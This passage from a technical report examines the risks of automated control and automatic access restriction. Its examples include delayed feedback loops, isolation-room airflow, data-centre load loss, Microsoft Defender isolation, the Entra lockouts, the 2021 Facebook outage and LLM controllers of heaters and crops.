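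Another remedy is a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of cases in which the system does not act on the prediction. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes it for medical risk scores. If the group is too small, the updated score is poor, and if it is too large, too many patients go without the benefit of the score. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines when withholding the score is acceptable. Holding back an action on a machine can endanger the people working beside it, so a plant should do so only if the worst outcome is a loss of money.

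Even then, holdouts are expensive. Gower-Winter and Krempl derive a formula for the smallest number of cases that can show whether predictions change outcomes. For the factory, where slowing a machine after an alarm cuts its chance of breaking down from 15% to about 8%, the formula gives about 135 alarms in each group. Twenty machines running around the clock would need about seven weeks to produce that many. Leaving 135 alarms without a response would cost about 750,000 dollars, and the trial would still miss the effect about half the time.

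Randomising only near the threshold is cheaper. At a probability of 4%, slowing the line and leaving it alone cost the same on average, so choosing between them at random costs almost nothing. A small error in the probability can also change the decision there.

Azure randomises on a large scale because moving virtual machines off a server has few drawbacks. Levy and colleagues describe a case in which Azure estimated a 70% chance that a server would fail and did nothing. The server crashed 31 hours later and took 17 virtual machines offline. Azure then built Narya, a system that uses rules and machine learning to predict failures and chooses at random among several responses, including doing nothing. Over time, it shifts towards the responses that work best. In nine experiments, Narya reduced interruptions by an average of 26% compared with a fixed plan. The best possible choices would have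 reduced them by 35%. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues describe Narya's successor in *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*. The newer system has been running since 2024 and still uses randomised tests to choose responses.

A plant that can't experiment can try to estimate from its records what would have happened without the action. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) does this with more than 4,000 maintenance contracts. A simple comparison could make maintenance look harmful, because machines that fail often may also get the most maintenance. The method corrects for this, but only if every kind of machine had some chance of receiving each level of maintenance. A controller that always slows the line when predicted risk exceeds 4% violates that condition, because its records contain no high-risk cases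 that it left alone. If it instead skips the action in a random 10% of alarms and logs each skip, each skipped case can be counted as ten when estimating what happens without the action. *Deoxys* (2024), a Microsoft system that recommends responses to unhealthy servers, also learns from past records without running new experiments.

When neither experiments nor good records are available, developers can give the uncertain cases partial weight. Li and colleagues count each server that Azure acted on as partly failed and partly healthy. The failed share matches how often the model's alarms were right before any actions affected the data. This raised the average score in the five-week test from 62.2% to 69.3%, close to the 72.5% obtained with true outcomes.

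CISA recommends setting performance thresholds below which a plant switches back to non-AI control. To apply one, the plant needs a measure of performance that its own actions haven't distorted. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial substitute that tracks disagreement between predictive models and doesn't require outcome data. This method can detect that a model has deteriorated, but it can't show whether a 15% risk estimate is still accurate.

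## How airflow, heat and production lines respond to automatic changes

A closed loop with sound sensors and a well-chosen threshold can still do harm, because equipment responds late and a change in one place affects conditions elsewhere. Engineers dealt with both problems long before AI. They also occur with learned controllers, and a slow model adds further delay.

### Delay and overcorrection

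Suppose a controller adjusts a temperature in regular steps. Let $e_t$ be the error at step $t$, meaning the distance from the setpoint in degrees. At every step the controller subtracts 1.2 times the current error, which is a fifth too much:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 1.2\,e_t = -0.2\,e_t$$

An error of 10 degrees becomes −2, then 0.4, and soon disappears. Now give the same controller a reading that is one step old:

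$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 1.2\,e_{t-1}$$

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reading | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading one step old | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |

At step 0 the error has only just appeared, so the old reading is still zero and the controller does nothing. At step 1 it subtracts 12. At step 2 it subtracts 12 again because its reading doesn't yet include the first correction. After that, it keeps correcting for an error that has already changed, and the swings grow by about 10% per step.

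The older the temperature reading, the smaller the correction has to be. Let $k$ be the correction as a multiple of the measured error, 1.2 in the example above. With a current reading, the error dies out for any $k$ between 0 and 2. With a reading one step old, $k$ has to be below 1, and the temperature overshoots unless $k$ is at most a quarter. With a reading two steps old, $k$ has to be below about 0.62 for the error to die out.

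When readings are delayed, a controller that acts more often has a lower limit on $k$. If readings are always 10 minutes old, a controller that acts every 10 minutes is one step behind and can use a $k$ of just under 1. If it acts every 2 minutes, it is five steps behind, and the limit is about 0.28. Five times as many commands therefore allow only about 40% more correction per hour. Speeding up the controller without lowering $k$ can make a stable loop start to swing.

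### Slow rooms and impatient controllers

A room that responds slowly to heating causes much the same trouble as a sensor that reports late. For example, a room might be 2 degrees too cold and have a time constant of 45 minutes. Every 15 minutes, the controller adds enough heat to remove the remaining error, as if its earlier commands had already taken full effect. Only 28% of the first command's effect has arrived by the first check, so the controller adds more heat then and again at the next check. The room reaches its setpoint after about 45 minutes and keeps warming, until it is 0.8 degrees too hot half an hour later.

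People also adjust slow systems again before the first change has taken effect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) let a learned controller run the heating of an occupied house in Madrid from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Because a heated floor responds slowly, occupants who felt no change soon after adjusting the target could adjust it again, which heated the house unnecessarily and worked against the controller. The researchers had explained the delay to the occupants but found it hard to get them to follow the advice.

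The controller acted twice an hour. In simulation, the team had tried up to 12 actions an hour and found no substantial gain, and more frequent commands could have made the heat pump's compressor start more often. The valves took one or two minutes to move, which hardly matters when decisions are half an hour apart. Lost Wi-Fi connections could cause longer delays. The relays that drove the valves sat in a metal enclosure that weakened the signal, and when a relay lost its connection, its valve could stay in the old position until the next decision, the same one-step delay as in the small model.

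Temperatures often approached or exceeded the upper comfort limit. The living room has a large glazed front, and on sunny days it kept warming with its heating valves fully closed. A heating controller can't remove heat from a room, so it can only limit overheating by heating less before the sun arrives, which a good forecast helps it do. The trial shows that a controller trained entirely in simulation can run a real house in mild weather. It didn't include a standard controller for comparison, so it can't show whether one would have done as well.

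*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of both methods in an occupied house in Indiana. Each method adjusted the thermostat of a heat pump for a month. Compared with a constant setpoint, reinforcement learning saved 20.9% of the heating energy (uncertainty range 3 to 38%) and model predictive control saved 18.1% (4 to 31%). These ranges overlap too much to rank the two methods. The reinforcement learning controller also kept the house cooler, which presumably accounts for part of its saving. The occupants reported discomfort three times, once while the controller was still adapting to the house and twice midway through the month.

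### Wear from too many commands

A controller can hold a temperature well and still wear out the equipment. Compressors wear most when they start, so the number of starts is a fair measure of wear. In *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) trained two controllers to run a simulated heat pump, using the same reward and changing only the training algorithm. The reward penalised discomfort, electricity cost and compressor starts. Each start cost 1.33 cents, the price of a 2,000-euro compressor spread over 150,000 starts.

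In the coldest two weeks, the test's built-in controller started the compressor 1.07 times a day. The controller trained with the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm never restarted it and varied its power instead. The one trained with Proximal Policy Optimisation switched the compressor between full power and off, starting it 4.29 times a day. The reward included a penalty of only about 6 cents a day for those starts, so training did little to discourage them.

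The zero depends partly on how Ahmed and colleagues defined running. They counted the compressor as running at anything above 0.1% of its capacity, and the controller's commands went as low as 0.7% in those weeks. They note that a real variable-speed compressor needs at least 10 to 20%, so some of those commands would probably have become stops on a real machine. The contrast between the two algorithms is still useful, because it means that a buyer can't judge from the reward function how hard a learned controller will work the equipment, and that someone has to count the starts.

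### Language models on slow tasks

Large language models (LLMs) can also act as controllers. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) tested whether five of them could use a heater and fans to make the temperature of a small box follow a changing target for about six hours, with new readings every minute. Qwen-3 14B stayed within 0.09 °C of the target on average. Mistral, half its size, lagged the target by 15 to 20 minutes and ran the heater in bursts. The two smallest models left the fan on while the box was several degrees too cold.

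When the instructions prioritized minimal heater use over accuracy, Mistral almost stopped heating and tried to warm the box with the fan, and its average error rose to 6.5 °C. Qwen-3 overshot less when it could first test its plans on a physics model that simulated the box 10 minutes ahead. All five models are far behind those of late 2026, so the small models' failures are weak evidence about current agents. The benefit of the physics model is more likely to last, since a controller that can predict the delay before heat arrives need not add more in the meantime.

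In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested an LLM controller on two laboratory heaters. Under a steady disturbance, it held the target about as well as an ordinary PID controller. It needed a checking step that simulated each proposed command and sent bad ones back for another try. Without the retries, it coped poorly with the heaters' nonlinear behaviour. For a simple process, a small model can also learn to copy an existing rule. In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026), a trained model followed almost the same path as a rule-based controller for 500 simulated steps and never overshot.

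However, every check and retry adds delay to the control loop. *ASTREA* (2025) used an LLM to supervise a learned controller that keeps spacecraft electronics cool. On the single processor core available, the LLM responded too slowly to work inside the real-time loop, but as a slow supervisor it cut the number of temperature violations in the first four hours from about 39 to 16.

A model's reasoning time matters little when the process it controls takes months. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) had agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna manage fertiliser and irrigation through a simulated wheat season of 241 days. On the site where a reinforcement learning controller had trained, the agents harvested 4,152 kg per hectare and the controller 5,976. With different weather, soil and location, the agents harvested 6,519 and the controller 110. The controller had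 trained for under three hours on a single site, so its 110 is a weak baseline. The way the agents avoided overcorrecting is more informative. After one dose of potassium, they saw its level in the soil rise, withheld a second dose and turned to nitrogen, which was falling.

### An isolation room

Coupling means that changing one quantity also changes others, which can quickly become dangerous in a hospital isolation room. The room contains airborne infection by extracting more air than it supplies, so air leaks in under the door. If the supply is 400 m³/h and the exhaust is 500 m³/h, the other 100 m³/h comes in from the corridor.

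A room with contaminated air receives 400 m³/h of supply air and exhausts 500 m³/h, so air flows in from the corridor. An energy-saving controller predicts that the room needs less ventilation and cuts the exhaust by 25%, to 375 m³/h. The room now receives 25 m³/h more than it exhausts, and the excess flows out into the corridor. Any cut above 20% reverses the flow. If the controller checks the room only every 15 minutes, about 6 m³ of contaminated air escapes before it can react, about a sixth of the air in a 40 m³ room.

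In the example room, exhaust already exceeds supply by too little before any cut. According to Curry TB Center's *Airborne Infection Isolation Rooms* (2023), a US guide to tuberculosis control, exhaust should exceed supply by 10% or 170 m³/h, whichever is greater. A room supplied with 400 m³/h therefore needs an exhaust of 570 m³/h. If that exhaust were cut by 25%, air would still flow inwards, but at only about 28 m³/h, a sixth of the required difference. Air currents from lifts and doors could easily overcome this flow.

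Cutting both fans by 25% lowers supply to 300 m³/h and exhaust to 375 m³/h, so 75 m³/h still flows in from adjacent spaces. But the exhaust also dilutes the infectious particles, and in a 40 m³ room the cut reduces air changes from 12.5 to 9.4 an hour, below the guide's minimum of 12. If the air mixes perfectly, clearing 99% of the particles after the patient leaves then takes about 30 minutes instead of 22. A controller that monitored only pressure would not detect this slower clearance.

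For these rooms, the guide also rules out variable-air-volume systems, which change the airflow to control temperature. On a hot afternoon, such a system might raise the supply from 400 to 520 m³/h to cool the room, which would reverse the flow even with the exhaust fan running normally.

Hospitals can have the wrong airflow without any AI. In *Cluster of SARS among Medical Students Exposed to Single Patient, Hong Kong*, Wong, Lee and colleagues (2004) measured the ventilation of a general ward four months after one patient had infected many people there in March 2003. The ward, which was not designed for isolation, received more air than it extracted. In the patient's section, the supply was 336 litres per second and the nearest exhaust grille extracted 87. Infection was associated with closeness to the patient, but the study doesn't show that the airflow caused the spread.

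### An oven on a production line

Suppose a belt carries products through a 10 m oven at 2 m/min, so each product heats for 5 minutes. A model predicts that the belt's motor is wearing out, and the system slows the belt by 25%, to 1.5 m/min. This reduces the strain on the motor, but each product now spends 6.7 minutes in the oven, a third longer, and may burn.

Lowering the oven temperature to compensate is difficult because the belt slows in seconds, while the oven cools much more slowly. If the oven's time constant is 20 minutes, it completes only about 22% of the temperature change in the first 5 minutes. Products already inside also spend different amounts of time in the oven. One that was halfway through when the belt slowed spends 5.8 minutes there, and one near the exit spends barely more than 5.

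The slowdown also affects the machines before and after the oven. Suppose the machine before the oven makes 60 products a minute. The oven's belt could carry all of them at full speed, but now takes only 45. The other 15 pile up each minute in the buffer between that machine and the oven. A buffer with room for 150 fills in 10 minutes, and the earlier machine then has to stop or slow down. The machine after the oven receives 15 fewer products a minute.

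Elektroniktidningen's account of the Swedish dryer trial points out that automatically slowing or stopping a machine differs from detecting that it is about to fail, because the intervention affects other parts of production. A change that seems minor at the motor can disrupt the line.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Stopping the belt altogether would be worse than slowing it. About 300 products would sit in a hot oven, where they could burn or catch fire. The safer course is to turn off the heat, stop feeding the oven and keep the belt moving until it is empty, even if that costs the motor another 5 minutes of wear. The safe state, the condition in which a process does least harm, depends on what the process is doing:

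| Process | Effect of stopping or reducing it | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust fan of an isolation room | Contaminated air reaches the corridor | Keep the exhaust running and cut the supply first |
| Belt through a hot oven | Products burn where they stand | Cut the heat and run the belt until the oven is empty |
| Cooling pump on a reaction that makes its own heat | The reaction heats up and speeds up | Keep cooling and stop the feed |
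| Heating in an empty building during frost | Pipes freeze | Hold a low minimum temperature |
| Press with a hand inside | The injury stops getting worse | Stop at once |

A rule such as "reduce power when in doubt" suits the press but not the exhaust fan. Curry TB Center tells hospitals to label the fans and ducts of isolation rooms, for example with an instruction to call the infection control coordinator before turning off the fan. Software that can switch off the fan needs the same instruction in a form it always checks.

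The safe state can also change with the hazard. An isolation room should draw air in from the corridor, but during a corridor fire it would draw in smoke, so some building codes require the small lobby outside such a room to be at the same pressure as the corridor or higher. A controller designed only for infection control would send air in the wrong direction during such a fire.

### Controllers that work against each other

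Controllers that work well alone can work badly together. In the small model, for example, two controllers act on the same temperature using readings one step old, and each subtracts 0.6 times the error. With either controller alone, the temperature would settle, since 0.6 is below the limit of 1. Together they subtract 1.2 times the error, so the swings grow. Testing each controller separately would not reveal this problem.

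Heating and cooling in adjacent rooms can work against each other without any oscillation. Suppose one controller heats an office to 22 °C, another cools the office next door to 20 °C, and the open doorway between them passes 200 watts per degree of difference. As long as the door stays open, the heater supplies 400 watts that the cooler removes, while both displays show the target temperature. Zech and colleagues cite this kind of conflict as a reason building engineers can't test two control strategies side by side, as web companies do with two versions of a page.

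When one controller adjusts another's setpoint, designers usually make the first much slower, so that the second settles before its setpoint changes again. Controllers that work side by side need either a shared limit or a rule that only one of them controls each quantity. Neither method accounts for an occupant who turns up the thermostat, and in the Madrid house the occupants were in effect a second controller.

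### Controllers that act together

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, and about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid. The fullest account is *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025 by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the continent's power grid. Rule-based protection caused the drop in demand, and no AI made any of the decisions.

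The power line's protection worked as designed. After a fault, equipment at each end automatically reconnects the line to test whether the fault has gone. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another, and there were six faults in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but each cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40% of normal.

The data centres also worked as designed. Their backup systems take over when the voltage drops, and many sites return to the grid once it recovers. Some sites also count disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until a person reconnects them. When the third fault came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW dropped off the grid and didn't return for hours.

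Both rules are reasonable, because reconnecting a line restores power quickly after the many faults that clear by themselves, and three dips in a minute are good reason to doubt a site's supply. NERC attributes most of the lost load to the interaction between the rules. Its timings suggest that the conflict depended on how closely the faults were spaced. The six faults came in three pairs, and if the pairs had been more than a minute apart, there would never have been three dips within a minute.

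The sudden loss of demand raised frequency and voltage. Frequency reached 60.047 Hz, against a normal 60 Hz, and settled in about four minutes. Operators had to switch off equipment that supports the voltage. NERC says the event caused no significant operating problems but warns that the risk grows with the number of data centres. It also warns that a large load reconnecting all at once would disturb the grid, so it advises grid operators to agree on reconnection rates with large customers.

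Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* reports a loss of about 1,800 MW of data-centre load in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure took out a line, the loss was about 3,800 MW, the largest such event the regional grid operator PJM has seen, according to Wharton (2026) in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. PJM puts the first drop at 2,970 MW, after which the voltage rose. Wharton says the high voltage then triggered further transfers, which would mean that the first data centres to protect themselves caused the disturbance that made a second group disconnect. The timeline from the local utility, Dominion, shows another 1,099 MW leaving about a minute after the first drop. The findings are preliminary, and the line's last reconnection attempts fell within the same minute, so they may have contributed.

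Switching to backup power is the safe state for a single data centre, but it endangers the grid when thousands of megawatts of load switch within seconds. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that PJM is considering "ride-through" standards, which would require large customers to stay connected through brief disturbances.

Predictive controllers could produce the same pattern without any fault on the line. Suppose 2,000 buildings use one vendor's model, and a forecast of high evening prices makes each of them cut the power it uses for cooling by 100 kW at 17:00 and resume at 19:00. Demand would fall by 200 MW at once and later rise by the same amount at once, even if the model is right about every building. If each building instead picks a random start time within half an hour, the change averages less than 7 MW a minute. A vendor can do that for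 its own customers, but somebody also has to check what happens when several vendors react to the same price.

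## Automatic access restriction on networks and doors

Security software disconnects a single computer, account or badge holder to protect everyone else, unlike the data centres in Virginia, which disconnected from a troubled grid to protect themselves. The restriction takes effect almost at once, so mistakes have to be prevented by checks beforehand and corrected by quickly restoring access.

### From risk score to release

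A policy sets which response each risk score permits, the software carries out that response, and a person or a timer later lifts the restriction.

Microsoft gives timings for an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. A user opened a malicious file, which made a legitimate Windows tool fetch and run the attacker's code. At 09:23:20 two detection engines raised alerts. The security software took 102 seconds to combine them, look for signs of spread and choose a response. It finished isolating the computer 26 seconds later, 128 seconds after the first alert, without any action by QNET's staff. That total excludes the time before detection. According to Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22.

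The policy in that case allowed isolation only at a precision of 99%, meaning that at least 99 of every 100 automatic actions should be responses to real attacks. Because that figure is an average, the mistaken isolations could be spread over many customers or could all affect one company in one morning.

Restrictions also differ in where they act. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* explains that Microsoft's older "device contain" action makes neighbouring computers block communication with the suspect computer, while the newer isolation acts on the suspect computer itself. A factory controller that doesn't run Microsoft's software would presumably still accept commands from a contained computer. Similarly, Microsoft can disable an account in the organisation's directory, which stops it everywhere, or "contain" it, which leaves the account active but makes protected machines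 refuse it.

Automatic blocks can be hard to lift safely. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes a system for automated network defence, gives the example of a stolen administrator account. Blocking the account obstructs the attacker, who still has the password. Lifting the block early lets the attacker back in, but keeping it forces the organisation to work without the account. The software can't resolve this alone, so it has to notify a person of what it has done and what remains to be fixed.

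### Mistaken lockouts

On Saturday 19 April 2025, administrators at many organisations found that Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, had marked staff accounts as compromised and blocked them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes how one administrator traced a block to a new Microsoft component. Within about a minute of appearing in the organisation's system, the component had cancelled the account's refresh tokens, the stored credentials that keep an app signed in.

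*Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout* (Apostol, 2025) reports that a company that manages accounts for other firms saw about a third of those accounts locked within an hour, and that another administrator received more than 20,000 alerts overnight. Both figures come from administrators' own posts, and Microsoft's statement gives no total.

According to that statement, quoted in Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025), Microsoft had found that it was storing some refresh tokens by mistake. When it cancelled them as a precaution, it accidentally generated warnings that the users' credentials might have leaked, and access policies then blocked the accounts. The statement dates the warnings to 20 April, a day after the lockouts, and nobody seems to have explained the difference. Administrators could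 restore access by marking users as safe or resetting their passwords.

Microsoft's explanation doesn't involve a model misjudging an account, so this was a failure of conventional automation. The affected organisations hadn't changed anything. A policy driven by an AI risk score would have the same weakness, because it would block anyone the score marks as risky, even when the score's supplier is at fault.

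Undoing automatic isolation can be slow, as a smaller case shows. In May 2020 a user, Mike Dickin, commented on *Automate Windows Defender ATP response action* (Goldshtein, 2019) that about 100 false alerts had caused an automated workflow to isolate about 80 machines. Dickin's team released them one by one overnight, but some releases seemed to have timed out, probably because the machines were offline. The help pages of Attic Security, a security vendor, describe a better arrangement for offline machines, in which the release waits in a queue until the machine reconnects.

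Software can also disrupt a computer's connections without isolating it from the network. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft Defender Flags DigiCert Certificates as Malware* that a faulty update classed genuine root certificates as malware and removed them from some Windows machines. Computers use these certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust, so a machine without them may refuse legitimate connections.

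Ordinary maintenance can also look like an attack. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), which proposes a framework for limiting automated cyber defence, describes two hypothetical cases. In the first, an approved bulk migration renames thousands of files on a server. The software classifies this as ransomware and isolates the server, which takes down a customer service. In the second, a clock drifts during maintenance, and many logins fail at once because one-time login codes depend on matching clocks. The software classifies the failures as someone trying stolen passwords and revokes every account in the organisation. In both cases, the software had no notice that maintenance was under way.

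### When the isolated device runs equipment

Isolating an office laptop costs one person some working time. The same command can do much more when the device is part of a physical process:

| Device | What isolation takes away | Narrower restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's workstation | The view of the process and the means to change setpoints | Block only its links to the office network and the internet |
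| Line controller | Commands from above and any readings that arrive over the network | Accept commands from one named workstation |
| Sensor gateway | Readings from every sensor behind it | Let readings out and nothing in |
| Bedside patient monitor | Alarms at the nurses' station | Allow traffic to the nurses' station only |

A controller wired directly to its sensor and valve keeps regulating when it is cut off from the network, but nobody can monitor or correct it from the control room. A controller that gets its readings over the network loses its control loop, so it needs the same fallback rule as for a failed sensor. A patient monitor still sounds its alarm in the room, but this helps only if someone is close enough to hear it.

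Isolating an operator's workstation leaves the operators unable to see the process even when an attacker really has taken over the machine, so high precision doesn't solve this problem. Limiting automatic isolation to workstations, as Microsoft does, doesn't solve it either. Operators often run a process from an ordinary Windows workstation, so somebody has to tell the software which workstations those are.

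OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university course notes, warns that the standard office IT responses of isolating a machine, wiping it and restoring it from backup can cause serious harm in operational technology (OT), because disconnecting a controller can stop production or create a hazard.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested learned defenders on a practice network. Blocking a machine also stopped its monitoring software from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see anything that happened on it. A defender that measured success by the number of alerts would have mistaken the missing alerts for success.

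Research on automated response in operational technology (OT) hasn't yet dealt with the physical side. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained software to defend an emulated plant with three supervisory computers and two water tanks. The software received only counts of network traffic. At each step it could do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. Against three types of attack, the better of their two methods performed nearly as well as a defender with full knowledge of the attacker's moves.

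In Le and Stadler's model, a tank is either normal or corrupted, and a reset makes it normal immediately. The model penalizes each reset but doesn't include water levels, so it can't represent a reset that leaves a tank overflowing. Le and Stadler say that real resets can temporarily disrupt operations and that they haven't yet considered operational safety. Their result shows that software can find an intruder from traffic counts, but not that its resets would be safe in a plant.

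CISA tells operators to limit active AI control of OT without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays, and says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The guidance doesn't ban automated defence, which it lists among the systems found on business networks. Le and Stadler find that OT security guidelines generally include resetting computers and isolating network segments but leave the decision largely to human operators.

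Newer US guidance calls for more automatic restriction, at least in principle. In April 2026 CISA and other federal agencies published a guide to "zero trust" in OT. WaterISAC's *CISA Guidance* (2026) summarises it as removing implicit trust and continuously checking access by identity, context and risk. Unlike a check at login, a continuous check can end an operator's access in the middle of a task. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security*, the guide rules out applying office methods directly to OT because of old equipment, limited visibility and the need to keep processes running.

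### The Facebook outage of 4 October 2021

In one well-documented case, Facebook's systems cut themselves off from the internet for several hours, with no attacker or AI involved. According to the company's engineering account, published the next day (Facebook, 2021), an engineer ran a command during routine maintenance to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. The command took down every backbone connection. A bug kept an audit tool from blocking the command.

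An automatic rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers translate web names into numerical addresses, and other networks find those servers through routes that the servers announce. Facebook had programmed each server to withdraw its routes if it couldn't reach the data centres, since that normally means the server's own connection is bad. When the backbone went down, all the servers lost contact with the data centres and withdrew their routes, so nobody could reach them even though they were still running.

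The rule makes sense for a single server, because traffic moves to a healthy one. It makes much less sense when the entire fleet follows it, as Andy Brezinsky pointed out in a message to a network operators' mailing list, quoted by Slabbert (2021). Each server checked only its own connection, so none could detect that it was among the last ones left.

Repair was slow because the engineers depended on the systems that had failed. They couldn't reach the data centres remotely, the failure of the name servers had broken many of their diagnostic tools, and the separate emergency network was down too. Facebook sent people to the sites, but the buildings were hard to enter and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. Activating the procedures that let people in and allowed them to work on the machines took extra time.

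Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees elsewhere couldn't get into their offices because their digital badges had stopped working.

Facebook concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. This is a reasonable defence of the locked buildings and hardened routers, but a weaker one of an emergency network that failed together with the main one. The account doesn't explain why the two failed together.

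### Doors

A fail-safe electric lock opens when the power fails. Magnetic locks are fail-safe because they hold only while current flows. A fail-secure lock stays locked from the outside during a power cut, and usually has a mechanical handle on the inside. It suits a server room, where a power cut shouldn't let a thief in, provided that people inside can still leave.

Building codes generally require that people can open an exit door from the inside without a key or special knowledge. US model codes allow some buildings to delay unlocking an exit door, typically by 15 seconds, provided the lock releases immediately when the fire alarm sounds or the power fails. A security system has to follow these rules even when its prediction has high confidence.

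A system that locks doors on a predicted threat can refuse entry but shouldn't prevent exit. This limits the harm from a wrong prediction, since a person whose badge is wrongly suspended is locked out of a room rather than trapped in it. Some laboratories and secure lobbies require a badge to leave, so suspending a badge there could trap its holder. Those doors need a release that bypasses the software, such as a button that cuts the lock's power directly.

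Refusing entry can be dangerous too. A nurse may need to get into the drug storeroom, a technician may need to reach a failing pump, and someone fleeing a fire or an attacker may need to get into a room. An automatic lockdown triggered by a predicted intruder would shut them all out. For such doors, alerting a guard is often better than locking the door, because the guard can check who is there.

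Badge doors also depend on the network to different degrees. If the door controller checks each badge with a central server, isolating that server stops everyone at the door. If the controller keeps its own copy of the permissions, the door keeps working, but so does any badge suspended during the outage, until the connection returns. That risk is probably acceptable for an office but might not be for a vault.

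### The case for speed

The main argument for automatic restriction is that an attacker can do a lot of damage while a request for approval waits. Microsoft says that waiting for a human at QNET could have let the attacker steal passwords and gain lasting access. This is the vendor's view of one incident, with no comparison, but invented numbers can illustrate the general point.

Suppose an intruder takes over another office computer every minute, each costs 2,000 dollars to restore, and approval to isolate a computer takes 20 minutes. If the alert is real, waiting for approval costs 40,000 dollars. If isolating a laptop costs 100 dollars in lost work, isolating it without waiting is cheaper on average whenever the probability of a real attack is above 0.25%. If the suspect computer runs a production line and isolating it stops the line for an hour, isolation costs 18,000 to 30,000 dollars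 at Roper's rates, and the threshold rises to between 45% and 75%.

Microsoft's 99% would clear both thresholds, so cost alone doesn't rule out automatic isolation on a production line. The stronger objections are that a stopped process can injure someone and that errors come in batches. Most plants can afford to have one line isolated by mistake for an hour, but they may not be able to afford having every line isolated at once because of a bad update.

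Evidence on AI agents that change networks by themselves is also limited. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed 185 works on AI in network and IT operations. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run a closed loop.

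### Restrictions that do less damage

A system can act quickly and still leave most things working if it restricts only part of the access. Instead of revoking every account, Kang and colleagues suggest slowing down login attempts, asking for extra proof of identity, or blocking only the addresses behind the suspicious attempts. In a plant, the equivalent is often to cut the links between the office and production networks and leave production running. This works only if the plant can run without the office systems, which should be checked beforehand. OT Security Notes advises writing and testing the firewall rules for this in advance, so that staff don't have to work out the syntax during an incident.

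Kang and colleagues also propose that each organisation declare in advance which responses are allowed for which assets, times and data. In their example, the software may isolate test machines by itself but needs two approvals for production accounts, and it only gives advice when it lacks current information on planned changes. The framework is untested, and its two cases are thought experiments.

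Many products already support lists of devices that the software never isolates. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes how customers can exempt user accounts, groups of devices and network addresses, and set for each device group whether the software acts alone, needs approval or does nothing. Microsoft recommends against exemptions because they weaken the protection, and an attacker who reaches an exempt machine indeed won't face an automatic response there. But if isolating a controller could hurt someone, it is better to exempt it and protect it with fixed rules about who may connect to it.

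A limit on how many machines the software can isolate would reduce the harm from a batch of errors. With a limit of 10 an hour, Dickin's workflow would have isolated 10 machines and then requested human help. Real ransomware also strikes many machines at once, so when the software reaches the limit, it should switch to a lighter restriction, such as blocking file sharing between machines, rather than stop responding.

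An expiry time ends a restriction that everyone has forgotten. Microsoft's automatic isolation ends after a set time, and in Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* the default for automatic isolation is one day. By contrast, Attic Security notes that an isolation ordered by hand stays until somebody lifts it. But a timer can also release a machine before anyone has cleaned it. With a one-day limit, a computer isolated on Friday evening is back on the network on Saturday evening. The system should warn a person before the timer runs out, and the time limit should depend on the device, from minutes for a machine that operators need to days for a spare laptop.

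Emergency access is for when all of this fails. It usually means one or two administrator accounts that no automatic policy can block, with credentials kept offline and an alarm whenever anyone uses them, since attackers would want them too. Without such an account, a lockout like the one in April 2025 could block the people who have to mark the other accounts as safe. Doors need a mechanical key, held by someone who can reach the site. Emergency access has to work without the login service, the name servers and the badge system, and the only way to be sure it does is to test it in a drill with those switched off. Facebook had for years run drills that took whole data centres offline, but it had never simulated losing the backbone.

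## Who may command the equipment

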